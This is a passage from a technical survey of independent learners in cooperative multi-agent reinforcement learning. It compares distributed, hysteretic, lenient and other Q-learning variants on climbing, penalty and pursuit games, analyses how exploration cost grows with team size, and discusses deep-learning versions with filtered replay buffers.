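The aspiration level is necessary because best replies alone can leave the team stuck. In the partially stochastic climbing game, b is the best reply to b, so neither agent would leave (b, b) on its own. But if the agents remember a phase at (a, a) with a score near 11, a score near 7 falls below their aspiration level and they start searching again. This keeps the useful part of the optimistic assumption, which is that a good result sets the standard for later ones. But each agent takes the maximum over averages from whole phases, not over single rewards, so one lucky payoff has little effect. A whole phase can still be lucky,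 so the agents forget old scores after a while.

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the probability of the team's baseline policy being optimal eventually stays above any chosen level below 1. They described this in 2021 as the first such guarantee, to their knowledge, for independent learners in stochastic games with many states. It requires that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and every agent observes the full state;
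- the agents share the same reward, or at least all strictly prefer the same set of joint policies;
- some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other;
- all agents begin and end their phases together;
- random actions within a phase are rare enough, and the tolerances small enough, for the game in question;
- satisfied agents rarely draw a random policy, and both the phases and the memory of past scores are long enough.

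The theorem establishes that suitable settings exist, but not how long a phase must be in a particular game. A second version guarantees convergence to an optimal policy, but the agents need a fixed aspiration level that separates optimal policies from all others, and the phases may have to grow longer over time.

This approach needs many steps, even for a small problem. Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated two agents with two states and two actions each (16 joint policies) and used phases of 5,000 to 10,000 steps. In the two tests with adaptive aspiration levels, the policy was optimal 43% and 64% of the time when satisfied agents drew a random policy with probability 0.05. Lowering this probability to 0.001 raised the figures to 95% and 97%.

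Even in this small game, agents that searched purely at random would need 16 phases on average to find a particular joint policy, or 80,000 steps with the shorter phases. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions, each agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, and two agents searching at random would need about 3.5 billion phases on average to find a particular pair, or 17 trillion steps. Best replies may shorten the search considerably, but the proof of optimality doesn't depend on them and gives no bound on how much time they save.

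## Tests of maximum-based and other table-based learners

Matignon and colleagues compared distributed Q-learning with ordinary averaging Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning, recursive FMQ and WoLF-PHC ("Win or Learn Fast Policy Hill-Climbing") on tasks ranging from the climbing game to a surface with 270 actuators. They left out lenient learning because they considered its settings too difficult to tune. WoLF-PHC was designed for competitive games. A WoLF-PHC agent learns averages but acts on a separate policy, which it shifts gradually toward the action with the highest value. It shifts this policy faster when the policy is doing worse than the average of the agent's past policies.

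### The climbing and penalty games

Each trial lasted 1,000 to 5,000 rounds, depending on the algorithm. At the end, the researchers checked whether the agents' preferred actions formed a best joint action. These are the success rates over 500 trials, with a dash for combinations they did not test:

| Algorithm | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Partially stochastic climbing game | Fully stochastic climbing game |
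|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Averaging Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | – | – |

All five algorithms always solved the penalty game when k was 0.

Distributed Q-learning succeeded in 7% of trials of the partially stochastic game. These trials must have ended before (b, b) first yielded 14, because a single payoff of 14 fixes both agents on b. The agents explored at a constant rate, with at least one exploring in 10% of rounds. At this rate, two agents that already prefer a receive a 14 about once in 6,800 rounds, but the trials lasted only 3,000. Longer trials should bring the success rate closer to zero.

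Wei and Luke report a higher figure, 28% of 10,000 runs, although their runs lasted 15,000 rounds. They tuned the exploration rate separately for each game, and found that zero worked best for distributed Q-learning in this game. Suppose the tables start at zero and the agents choose at random until they receive a positive payoff, then repeat that joint action forever. The first positive payoff is equally likely to come from (a, a), (b, c) or (c, c), and half as likely to come from (b, b), whose payoff is zero half the time. The chance of settling on (a, a) is then 1/3.5, or about 29%, so luck alone would produce roughly the reported 28%.

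Wei and Luke also paired a lenient learner with a maximum-based agent, a distributed Q-learner that explored 10% of the time. This pair found (a, a) in only 56 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,930 for two lenient learners.

The two studies agree closely on the deterministic climbing game, where averaging learners succeeded 16% of the time in one and 17% in the other. They differ on the fully stochastic version, where Wei and Luke report success rates of 26% for hysteretic Q-learning and 87% for recursive FMQ, compared with 0% and 58% in the earlier study by Matignon and colleagues. However, the two studies used slightly different payoffs for this version. When agent 1 plays c and agent 2 plays b, the average payoff is 6 in the earlier study and 0 in Wei and Luke's.

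### How much depends on tuning

The 97% for averaging learners in the penalty game required a carefully chosen exploration schedule. Matignon and colleagues used Boltzmann exploration with a starting temperature of 5,000, which they multiplied by 0.997 after every round. Changing only this factor gave very different success rates:

| Factor per round | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
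| Success rate | 0% | 62% | 84% | 97% | 73% |

They found their settings by trial and error, and describe the process as based more on intuition than on theory.

Palmer (2019), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, repeated many of these tests with 1,000 runs per setting. He reproduced the result for the 0.997 schedule, at 96%, and found three other schedules that reached 99%. He also tested the settings with which Wei and Luke's averaging learners had solved the penalty game in 99.97% of runs with a penalty of −10. He obtained the same rate with that penalty, but 0% with a penalty of −100.

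Hysteretic Q-learning has a similar weakness. Palmer found that each time the climbing game's penalties increased, it needed a smaller learning rate for lowering its value estimates. Distributed Q-learning needs neither this adjustment nor exploration that decreases over time, so its perfect scores in deterministic games depend less on tuning than those of hysteretic Q-learning.

Palmer did not reproduce every earlier result. Using Wei and Luke's settings for recursive FMQ in the fully stochastic climbing game, he measured 37% instead of 87%, and his best setting reached 65%. He left out distributed Q-learning because it is known to handle randomness poorly, so his work does not check its figures of 7% and 28%.

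### The penalty game with two to five agents

Matignon and colleagues also designed a penalty game for larger teams. Each agent chooses a, b or c, and the payoffs are as follows:

- 10 if at least half the agents play a and the rest play c;
- −100 if fewer than half play a and the rest play c;
- 2 if at least half play b and the rest play c;
- 0 otherwise.

In the stochastic version, the payoff of 2 becomes either 12 or 6, with equal probability.

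Distributed Q-learning, averaging Q-learning and WoLF-PHC succeeded in all 500 trials of the deterministic game for every team size. Hysteretic Q-learning and recursive FMQ succeeded in at least 91% of trials. The maximum update therefore had no advantage over a well-tuned averaging learner in this game, despite the penalty of −100.

The stochastic game gave these success rates:

| Agents | Rounds per trial | Distributed | Averaging | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ | WoLF-PHC |
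|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 0% | 6% | 14% | 92% | 0% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 0% | 10% | 56% | 94% | 1% |

Distributed Q-learning failed every time because its table records 12 for b and only 10 for a. The agents lost only 1 per round by choosing b, because b's payoffs of 12 and 6 average 9.

This also makes the two versions hard to compare, since the second-best outcome is worth 2 in one and 9 in the other. The averaging learners may have declined with four and five agents partly because of the smaller gap between the best and second-best outcomes, and not only because of the noise. Matignon and colleagues also changed several settings as the team grew. For recursive FMQ, they lowered the update rate of the frequency estimate from 0.01 for two agents to 0.0001 for five.

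### Boutilier's coordination game

In the first state of Boutilier's coordination game, only agent 1's action matters. If it plays b, the game always ends with a safe payoff of 7. If it plays a, the agents enter a second state, where matching actions bring the best outcome and mismatched actions bring a penalty k. In the stochastic version, the safe payoff is 14 or 0 with equal probability.

After 10,000 learning steps, Matignon and colleagues let the agents follow their preferred actions and recorded how often they reached the best outcome. Over 200 trials, the results were:

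| Algorithm | Deterministic, k = 0 | Deterministic, k = −100 | Stochastic, k = 0 | Stochastic, k = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Averaging Q-learning | 100% | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 8% | 100% | 14% |

Every failed trial ended at the safe outcome. Distributed Q-learning ended there because the payoff of 14 again made the safe path look better than the risky one. With k = 0, randomness in a single payoff made distributed Q-learning fail every trial of a task that the other three algorithms always solved.

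The low scores for averaging learners at k = −100 partly reflect the test's design. In games with several states, Matignon and colleagues kept exploration constant for every algorithm to treat them equally. This suits distributed Q-learning, but averaging and hysteretic learners do better when exploration fades. At the learning rate used, 0.1, one exploratory mismatch would lower an averaging agent's estimate for an action from 10 to −1, well below the safe payoff.

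Wei and Luke's averaging learners, by contrast, solved Boutilier's game in all 10,000 runs. Their version of the game had a penalty of −10, which would lower the same estimate only to 8 at that learning rate.

### Wei and Luke's twelve games

Boutilier's game was one of twelve in Wei and Luke's comparison. All have two agents with two or three actions each, and the largest has 13 states. Wei and Luke tuned each algorithm for each game, partly by hand and partly with an automated search. They counted a policy as correct if the agents act optimally when they follow it. The table gives the share of correct policies in 10,000 runs, rounded to whole percentages:

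| Game | Distributed | Averaging | Hysteretic | Lenient (LMRL2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | | | | |
| Boutilier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing | 100% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty, k = −10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heaven and Hell | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient 1 | 100% | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| Relative Overgeneralization 1 | 100% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative Overgeneralization 2 | 93% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
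| **Stochastic** | | | | |
| Partially stochastic climbing | 28% | 18% | 75% | 99% |
| Fully stochastic climbing | 39% | 18% | 26% | 90% |
| Gradient 2 | 13% | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Common Interest | 21% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative Overgeneralization 3 | 23% | 53% | 27% | 73% |

The 93% in Relative Overgeneralization 2 is surprising for a deterministic game. It doesn't contradict the convergence proof, which assumes unlimited exploration. But too little exploration probably isn't the cause, because the agents explored 40% of the time for 30,000 steps and would have tried every joint action in the first state hundreds of times.

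Comparing Gradient 1 with Gradient 2 isolates the effect of noisy rewards. The two games have the same states and nearly all the same average payoffs, but the payoffs in Gradient 2 are random. Distributed Q-learning produced 9,999 correct policies in Gradient 1 and 1,266 in Gradient 2. The noise also hurt the averaging learners, but much less.

In Common Interest, the randomness that matters is in the transitions between a poorer and a richer state. In the poorer state, the agents receive 0.7 if both play b and 0.6 if they choose different actions. Different actions lead to the richer state 90% of the time, whereas (b, b) does so 10% of the time. Once (b, b) has led to the richer state, the maximum update values it as if it always did, and its extra 0.1 in immediate reward makes it look best. Agents that act on this estimate receive an average of 0.85 per step instead of 0.96, about a tenth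 less.

Relative Overgeneralization 3 is even harder for a maximum-based learner. The joint action (a, a) leads to a state worth 10 50% of the time, (c, c) 40% of the time, and the other combinations of b and c 30% of the time. Since each of an agent's three actions can lead to that state, the maximum update eventually gives them all the same value. The best exploration rate Wei and Luke found for distributed Q-learning was again zero.

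Distributed Q-learning did better than averaging in both stochastic climbing games, but this doesn't mean that its values were right. In the fully stochastic version, the agents explored only 1% of the time. At that rate, agents that already prefer action a get a reward of 14 from (b, b) about once in 180,000 rounds, so they would rarely see it in a run of 15,000.

Wei and Luke also counted "complete" policies, which are optimal in every state, including those the agents would never visit. By this measure, distributed Q-learning was among the statistically best methods in six games. Only lenient learning did better, with eight. This ranking depends heavily on the choice of games, since seven of the twelve are deterministic.

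### Pursuit tasks

Matignon and colleagues also tested two predators hunting one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. To capture the prey, one predator must move onto its cell while the other stands still beside it. A capture brings a reward of 10. If one predator attacks without support, or if the two collide, each receives −50. Moves go as intended 80% of the time and are otherwise random. The prey moves randomly.

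After 10,000 learning trials, distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial of 1,000 steps. Hysteretic Q-learning and WoLF-PHC made about 40, and averaging learners made the fewest. The penalties over the last 1,000 trials, in which the agents followed their learned policies without exploring, were:

| Algorithm | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 6,109 |
| WoLF-PHC | 3,738 |
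| Hysteretic Q-learning | 3,333 |
| Averaging Q-learning | 2,325 |

Captures alone overstate how well distributed Q-learning performed. If each penalty is counted once, its predators gained about 250 per trial from captures but lost about 305 to penalties, so they would have scored higher by standing still. The hysteretic predators gained about 400 and lost 167.

In a second task, four predators had to surround the prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Each saw only the rough direction of the others and whether they were near or far. Many positions therefore produced the same observation, and an action that succeeded in one could fail in another, so outcomes looked random to the agents.

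Distributed Q-learning did not learn to coordinate in this task. The task had no penalties to ignore, so the likely cause is that an action's value reflected the best of the positions that could produce the same observation. Averaging learners needed more than 5,000 trials to make their first captures but then improved quickly. Hysteretic learners made their first captures at about the same time but improved more slowly. WoLF-PHC had the best average, but its results were split between three runs that reached about 100 captures per trial and two that had none.

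Both pursuit experiments had only five runs per algorithm, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The best possible number of captures is also unknown, so Matignon and colleagues could rank the algorithms but not determine how close 40 captures is to the optimum.

### A surface of 270 actuators

The largest test simulated a surface of 9 × 30 actuators that pushes a small object toward a goal. Each actuator is an independent agent that can push in one of four directions or do nothing. It observes the object's position but not the other actuators' actions. All the agents receive a reward of 10 when the object reaches the goal and −50 whenever it touches the east or west edge. Only the 16 actuators under and beside the object affect it at any moment.

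Distributed Q-learning also failed here, and its agents did not learn to avoid the edges. Each actuator had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting randomly, so at least one of the 16 relevant actuators misfired in about 1.6% of steps. A misfire can also disrupt the rule for storing preferred actions, because the agent records the action it chose rather than the one its actuator carried out. This noise may not be the only cause of the failure. Sixteen actuators with five actions each have about 150 billion joint actions, and the convergence proof requires trying all of them.

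Averaging learners did much better. After 300 trials, they needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with 3 for the best policy without noise. These figures are averages over 100 runs, so they are more reliable than the pursuit results. The object still touched an edge about four times per trial, so the team received about 200 in penalties for every 10 it earned at the goal. Hysteretic learners performed similarly but were slower to avoid the edges. WoLF-PHC learned stable policies, though slowly and with many penalties.

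The choice of update matters less in some tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested their optimistic learners on a cooperative ball-balancing task. Three versions averaged between 168.1 and 169.2 points, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. The largest gap, 2.1 points, is about half the standard deviation of ordinary Q-learning's scores.

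## What grows with the number of agents: storage and exploration

In distributed Q-learning, the values that an agent stores for its own actions don't multiply as the team grows, but the time until the team first tries its best joint action can grow exponentially. Two surveys seem to disagree about whether the algorithm suits large teams, but both are right because they address different quantities. Buşoniu and colleagues list it among the few algorithms whose complexity is "not exponential in the number of agents", though only in restricted settings. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad write that it performs poorly in high-dimensional problems, and they blame its overestimated values together with the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of cases as a problem gains variables.

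### Storage

In Matignon and colleagues' example of seven agents with six actions each, the whole team stores 42 own-action values per state instead of 6⁷ = 279,936 joint-action values. An eighth agent would add six own-action values, but it would multiply the number of joint-action values by six. Choosing an action also takes less computation, because an agent looks for the highest of six values instead of 279,936.

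These counts are per state, and the number of states can also grow with the team. In the pursuit task with two predators, a state consists of both predators' positions relative to the prey. Each predator has 100 possible relative positions, so each predator's table holds 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000 entries. A third predator on the same grid would raise this to 5 million entries per predator, and a fourth to 500 million, although each predator would still store values only for its own five actions.

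Coarser observations can limit this growth. In the task with four predators, each predator distinguished only 16 positions for each teammate and for the prey, which gave 16⁴ × 5 = 327,680 entries. Exact positions on that 7 × 7 grid would have required about 29 million. But the coarse view also made outcomes look random, and distributed Q-learning failed. (Neural networks, which estimate values without a separate entry for each state, are another way to save memory.)

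On the surface with 270 actuators, the state was the object's position, which had 203 possible values regardless of the number of actuators. Together, the agents stored 203 × 5 × 270 = 274,050 values. A joint table would have needed 5²⁷⁰ values for each state, a number with 189 digits.

### Waiting for the best joint action

The maximum update can record the reward of the best joint action only after the agents have played it. Suppose that n agents have |A| actions each, that one joint action is best, and that everyone chooses uniformly at random. The agents then play the best joint action with probability p = 1/|A|ⁿ in each round. Let T be the expected number of rounds until they do. They always use one round, and with probability 1 − p they are back where they started, so

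T = 1 + (1 − p) × T

which gives T = 1/p = |A|ⁿ.

Under ε-greedy exploration the wait can be much longer. Suppose every agent currently prefers a wrong action. An agent then plays its part of the best joint action only if it explores and happens to pick the right action, which has probability ε/|A|. All n agents must do this in the same round, so the expected wait is

T = (|A|/ε)ⁿ

With three actions per agent and ε = 0.1, the figures are:

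| Agents | Own-action values per state, whole team | Joint-action values per state | Rounds until the best joint action, uniform play | Rounds if all must deviate at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 27 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 243 | 243 | 24 million |
| 10 | 30 | 59,049 | 59,049 | 590 trillion |

At one round per second, the last wait would take about 19 million years.

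The trade-off is even worse for averaging learners, which need low global exploration because exploring teammates distort their averages. If the team keeps the probability that anyone explores in a given round at 10%, each of two agents can explore 5.1% of the time, but each of five only 2.1%. When all agents must deviate at once, the average wait is then about 3,400 rounds for two agents and 62 billion for five. Distributed Q-learning can avoid this limit in deterministic games because penalties during exploration don't change its values or preferred actions. If low rewards during training do no harm, five agents could choose actions uniformly at random throughout training and would need 243 rounds on average.

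Observing teammates' actions doesn't remove the exponential growth. If one of the 243 joint actions gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, a central learner that never repeats a joint action finds the right one after 122 rounds on average, about twice as fast as random play. No algorithm can do better without further information, because a reward of 0 rules out only the joint action just tried. The long search is therefore due to the game and not to the maximum update.

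A learning rate below 1 adds to the delay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyze estimates that never fall and move only a fraction α of the way toward a higher return. After t tries of an action, the expected gap between its estimate and the highest possible return is at most

initial gap × (1 − cα)ᵗ

where c is the probability that the teammates play their part of the best joint action. If they choose at random among three actions each, c is 1/3ⁿ⁻¹. With α = 0.1, this bound falls to a tenth of its initial value after 68 tries for two agents, about 1,900 for five and about 450,000 for ten.

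Zhang and colleagues give the complexity of their method as |A| per agent, compared with |A|ⁿ for an earlier method that evaluates every combination of actions. Like the figure for distributed Q-learning, this one measures only computation. The amount of exploration needed still grows exponentially with the number of agents, and c includes that growth.

Their method tries to raise c by having agents favor actions with high optimistic estimates when they explore. Suppose five agents each pick the right action in 90% of exploratory moves. With ε = 0.1, the wait until all five play it together falls from 24 million rounds to about 170,000. But the agents must first see high returns before they can learn which actions to favor, and early in training they still explore almost uniformly.

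### Improving one agent at a time

The wait is longest when no smaller change improves the reward. Suppose instead that five agents all prefer b and the reward equals the number of agents playing a. There are still 243 joint actions and only one is best, but the team can now improve the reward by switching one agent at a time to a.

If m agents still prefer b, the probability that exactly one of them switches to a while the other four agents repeat their preferred actions is m × (1/30) × 0.933⁴, again with ε = 0.1. The reward then exceeds the previous maximum, so every agent stores its part of the new joint action. Adding the expected waits for m = 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives about 90 rounds, which is an upper bound because several agents may also switch at once.

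In the larger climbing game, where action a gives a reward of 11 if everyone plays it and −30 if anyone deviates, there is no such path, because the first agents to switch to a only bring the team a penalty. One can therefore predict little about how long exploration will take from the number of joint actions without also knowing how many agents must switch together.

### Rewards at the end of a long sequence

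In games with many steps, the agents must also pass the value of good outcomes back to earlier states. Suppose a task has five states in a row, each with one correct joint action, and only the last correct joint action brings a reward. If any mistake sends the agents back to the start, two agents that each choose randomly among three actions succeed on average once in 9⁵ = 59,049 attempts. Five such agents succeed about once in 847 billion attempts.

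The first success raises only the values in the last state. To raise the values in the fourth state, the agents must get through the first four states again, which takes two random agents another 6,561 attempts on average. In total, they need an average of 66,429 attempts before the values in the first state rise.

If a mistake only leaves the agents where they are, the task is far easier. Each passage then takes 5 × 9 = 45 rounds for two agents and 5 × 243 = 1,215 for five. The value reaches the first state on the fifth passage, after about 225 rounds for two agents and 6,075 for five.

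### Why some large teams still succeed

Many joint actions may be equally good. In the five-agent penalty game, a team receives 10 if at least three agents play a and the rest play c. Of the 243 joint actions, 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 meet this condition, so agents acting at random find one after about 15 rounds on average, instead of the 243 expected if only one were good.

Having many best joint actions also helps agents that have already settled on a worse one. Suppose three agents prefer b and two prefer c, a combination that pays 2. With ε = 0.1, they reach one of the 16 best joint actions after about 24,000 rounds on average, usually when the three agents playing b all switch to a in the same round. If only one joint action were best and all five agents had to switch, this would take about a thousand times longer.

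A large team can also succeed when few of its members interact at once. Matignon and colleagues draw this conclusion from the actuator surface, where only 16 of the 270 agents affect the object at any moment. Averaging learners made good progress there, though distributed Q-learning did not. Those 16 agents have 150 billion joint actions, but many have the same effect because the object moves according to a weighted sum of the agents' pushes, with a weight of 3 for each of the ten actuators beside the object and 1 for each of the six beneath it. They conclude that "the size is not always a problem", but they also stress how many trials even small matrix games require, and doubt that such algorithms can learn complex applications in a realistic time.

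Sparse interaction helps most if the rewards are also separate. Suppose ten agents form five pairs and each pair plays the climbing game. If each pair receives its own payoff, all five will have seen the highest payoff, 11, after about 20 rounds of random play. If all ten agents receive only the sum, random play reaches the maximum of 55 on average once in 59,049 rounds. Exploring around the preferred joint action works better than random play here, because the team can improve one pair at a time. With ε = 0.1, distributed Q-learning needs at most about 3,600 rounds on average to find the maximum.

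### More rounds bring more lucky rewards

In stochastic games, the extra rounds that a larger team needs also give it more chances to record a misleading reward. Suppose the best joint action always gives a reward of 11, while every other joint action gives 14 once in a thousand plays and 0 otherwise. Once the agents have seen a 14, they never switch to the action that gives 11. Under uniform play with three actions per agent, the probability that a 14 comes before the first 11 is 0.8% for two agents, 19% for five and 98% for ten.

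With two agents, a designer could stop training early. After 50 rounds, the pair has a 99.7% chance of having found the 11 and only about a 4% chance of having seen a 14. Ten agents need about 177,000 rounds for a 95% chance of finding the 11, and by then they will have seen around 177 lucky payoffs of 14.

Gaussian noise has a similar effect. Suppose every reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the best joint action is worth 3 while all the others are worth 0. By the time a team first plays the best joint action under uniform play, each agent has typically tried each of its own actions about 3ⁿ⁻¹ times. The highest error in that many rewards is 0.8 on average for two agents, 2.4 for five and 4.0 for ten. A true advantage of 3 is easy to see with two agents, but with ten it is smaller than the average highest error. If the ten agents play 100 times longer, the highest reward from the best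 joint action averages about 5.5, compared with about 5.0 for a wrong own action. The right action then stands out, but both values are far too high.

Overestimation and the number of joint actions can therefore make each other's effects worse, which supports Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad in naming both as causes.

### Guarantees that avoid exponential cost

Some independent learners have guarantees that don't require exponential storage or exploration, but usually for a weaker goal than the best joint policy, such as a Nash equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, prove that agents unaware of each other can converge to an equilibrium in a large class of games, including cooperative ones. Yongacoglu and colleagues designed their later method, which has long evaluation phases, to find the optimal joint policy instead, because an equilibrium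 can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

The game with a single payoff of 1 among 243 joint actions is an extreme case. An agent can improve on a payoff of 0 by changing only its own action if the other four agents already play their parts of the best joint action, which is true in only ten of the joint actions that pay 0. The other 232 are all equilibria, so an algorithm can find an equilibrium almost immediately without learning anything useful.

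Equilibria are easier to find in cooperative games than in games with conflicting interests. In a cooperative game, a change that improves one agent's reward improves everyone's, so a series of such changes can't return to where it started. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives a lower bound on the samples needed to find an equilibrium in cooperative games. The bound grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 15 for five agents with three actions each, rather than their product, 243.

 

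Another goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its recommended action, and no agent can gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the recommendations. *V-Learning* (2021) calls the growth in the number of joint actions the "curse of multiagents" and presents a decentralized algorithm that avoids it. The number of samples that V-learning and later algorithms need for this goal grows polynomially with the largest number of actions any one agent has, according to the summary in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026). For Nash equilibria in games with conflicting interests, the number of samples needed can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

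Wang extends the favorable result to agents that prepare for the worst case among transition probabilities close to the estimated ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

S × A* × H⁵ × D⁴ / ε⁴

samples, where S is the number of states, A* the largest number of actions of any agent, H the number of steps and ε now the permitted error. D is at most H and shrinks as the agents allow for larger changes in the probabilities. An earlier bound contains the product of all the action counts but has lower powers of the other terms. With three actions per agent, H = 10, D = 2 and ε = 0.1, the new bound becomes smaller at about 12 agents. The learner also knows the rewards and can query a simulator for any state and joint action, so it doesn't have to reach them by exploring.

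None of this guarantees the best joint action. In the climbing game, a mediator that always recommends (b, b) satisfies the definition, because an agent that ignores the recommendation receives less than 7. The agents would then receive 7 instead of the 11 that the best joint action pays.

Symmetry can also reduce storage and exploration. If agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents choosing each action matters. The five-agent penalty game has 243 joint actions but only 21 combinations of these counts. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) applies a related idea to a global agent that learns from a sample of k local agents. The method's error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and the number of samples it needs depends on k instead of the total number of agents. The goal is again an approximate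 Nash equilibrium.

### When agents barely affect one another

Independent Q-learning can come close to the best joint policy if the agents' states evolve almost separately. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, measure how far a system is from this condition with a "dependence level", ℰ. They compare the real transition probabilities with those of the closest model in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. ℰ is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event, over all states and joint actions. If the agents don't affect one another's states, ℰ is zero.

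Their agents use the ordinary averaging update, and each observes only its own state and its own reward, between 0 and 1. The team's reward is the sum. After K steps, the shortfall from the best joint policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The other does not shrink with more data and is at most

8nγℰ / (1 − γ)³

The proof requires exploration that keeps reaching every state and joint action, but the bound contains no explicit factor of |A|ⁿ.

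With γ = 0.9, the permanent part equals 7,200nℰ, while the highest possible return is only 10n, so the bound is informative only if ℰ is below about 0.0014. Independent learning may still work above that level, since the actual shortfall may be much smaller than the bound.

Jin and colleagues note that the analysis also covers rewards that are not a sum of individual terms, but with an additional error that depends on how far the rewards are from the best approximation by such a sum. In the climbing game, even the best approximation is off by 19.5 in at least one cell. Predicting −9.5 everywhere, regardless of the actions, would be off by at most 20.5, so a sum of individual terms captures almost nothing of what makes the game difficult.

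*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) measures dependence with a graph of which agents affect which others. It studies policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agents' policies directly in the direction that seems to raise the return. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of agents if none affect each other, and with the fourth power if all do. Both rates are polynomial, but these methods can stop at a policy that only a joint change by several agents would improve.

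Letting a few agents share information can lower the dependence level ℰ. In an example with three agents, Jin and colleagues merged two of them into a single learner. ℰ was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, depending on which two they merged, and the grouping with the lowest ℰ performed best over 100 runs. Larger groups would reduce the dependence further, but each group's table would again grow with the product of its members' numbers of actions. Jin and colleagues leave open how best to balance dependence against table size.

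## Neural-network versions for agents that share no information

In large tasks, a table with an entry for every state and action becomes impractical. Each agent can instead train a neural network that takes a description of the state and estimates the value of each of the agent's actions. The estimates depend on numbers called weights. Each training step changes the weights slightly to move an estimate toward its target.

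### Why the maximum update does not carry over

A network can't store a maximum such as 11 separately for each state, because the same weights produce the estimates for all states. Training on one state can lower the estimate for another, even if nothing bad has happened there.

An agent could skip every training step whose target is below its current estimate, but each remaining step would move the estimate only part of the way to the higher target. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, one reward of 11 raises an estimate of 0 to 1.1. Dam (2022) points out in *Deep Maximum Q-Learning* that agents that only skip low targets are therefore unlikely to reach the highest value they have encountered.

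Storing the best target outside the network creates a different problem, because the target includes the network's own estimate of the next state. Suppose a deterministic game has one state and one action, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. The true value is 10. If the network's estimates have random errors of up to 0.5 in either direction, the highest stored target climbs toward 14.5, since 1 + 0.9 × (14.5 + 0.5) = 14.5. The maximum update is exact in this game when the agent uses a table, but with a network it retains approximation errors as if they were good outcomes.

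Experience replay adds another problem. Deep Q-learning agents usually train on random samples of past transitions stored in a replay buffer. An independent learner's buffer contains its own actions but not its teammates', so it mixes outcomes from their old and new policies. Suppose half of agent 1's tries of action a in the climbing game came when agent 2 chose at random, and half when agent 2 played a 90% of the time and b and c 5% each. Action a now yields an average reward of 8.4, but its average in the buffer is only 1.0.

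Old data can still help a maximum-based learner, since a good outcome from an old policy may still be achievable. However, a stored target depends on the network's weights when it was computed. Dam considered recomputing old targets with the current weights, but this would require reprocessing whole histories for every update.

### Discarding episodes that look like failed coordination

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with penalties by keeping them out of the replay buffer. They turned the climbing game into a task with many steps, in which two firefighters on a grid each collect one piece of equipment and then meet at a fire. The explosive, extinguisher and blanket correspond to actions a, b and c. The only reward comes at the end:

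| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | Explosive | Extinguisher | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explosive** | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| **Extinguisher** | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Blanket** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the partially stochastic version, two extinguishers yield a reward of 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Palmer and colleagues estimate that the task has at least 16 million state-action pairs.

Each agent keeps a separate buffer and an interval of acceptable returns for each type of equipment:

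1. During initial random exploration, the agent records the highest return for each type. The interval's lower end starts at the same value.
2. Whenever an episode's return comes close to the highest one, the agent lowers the lower end slightly.
3. The agent stores an episode only if its return reaches both the lower end and a second limit, the mean of recent returns minus one standard deviation.
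4. It trains its network on the stored episodes with the ordinary averaging update of Double DQN.

The method is meant to exclude the −1 caused by mismatched equipment but keep the 0 caused by bad luck, so that the extinguisher's value comes out near 0.6 instead of 1. It therefore assumes that failed coordination gives a lower reward than bad luck. It also requires what Palmer and colleagues call an oracle, which labels each episode with the plan the agent followed. Here the oracle checks which equipment the agent picked up.

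Chance can still inflate the values if the assumption is wrong. The wet floor, for example, gives 10 in nine trips out of ten and −100 in the tenth. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 33, so the second limit is −34. The agent therefore discards every −100, and the short route again appears to be worth 10.

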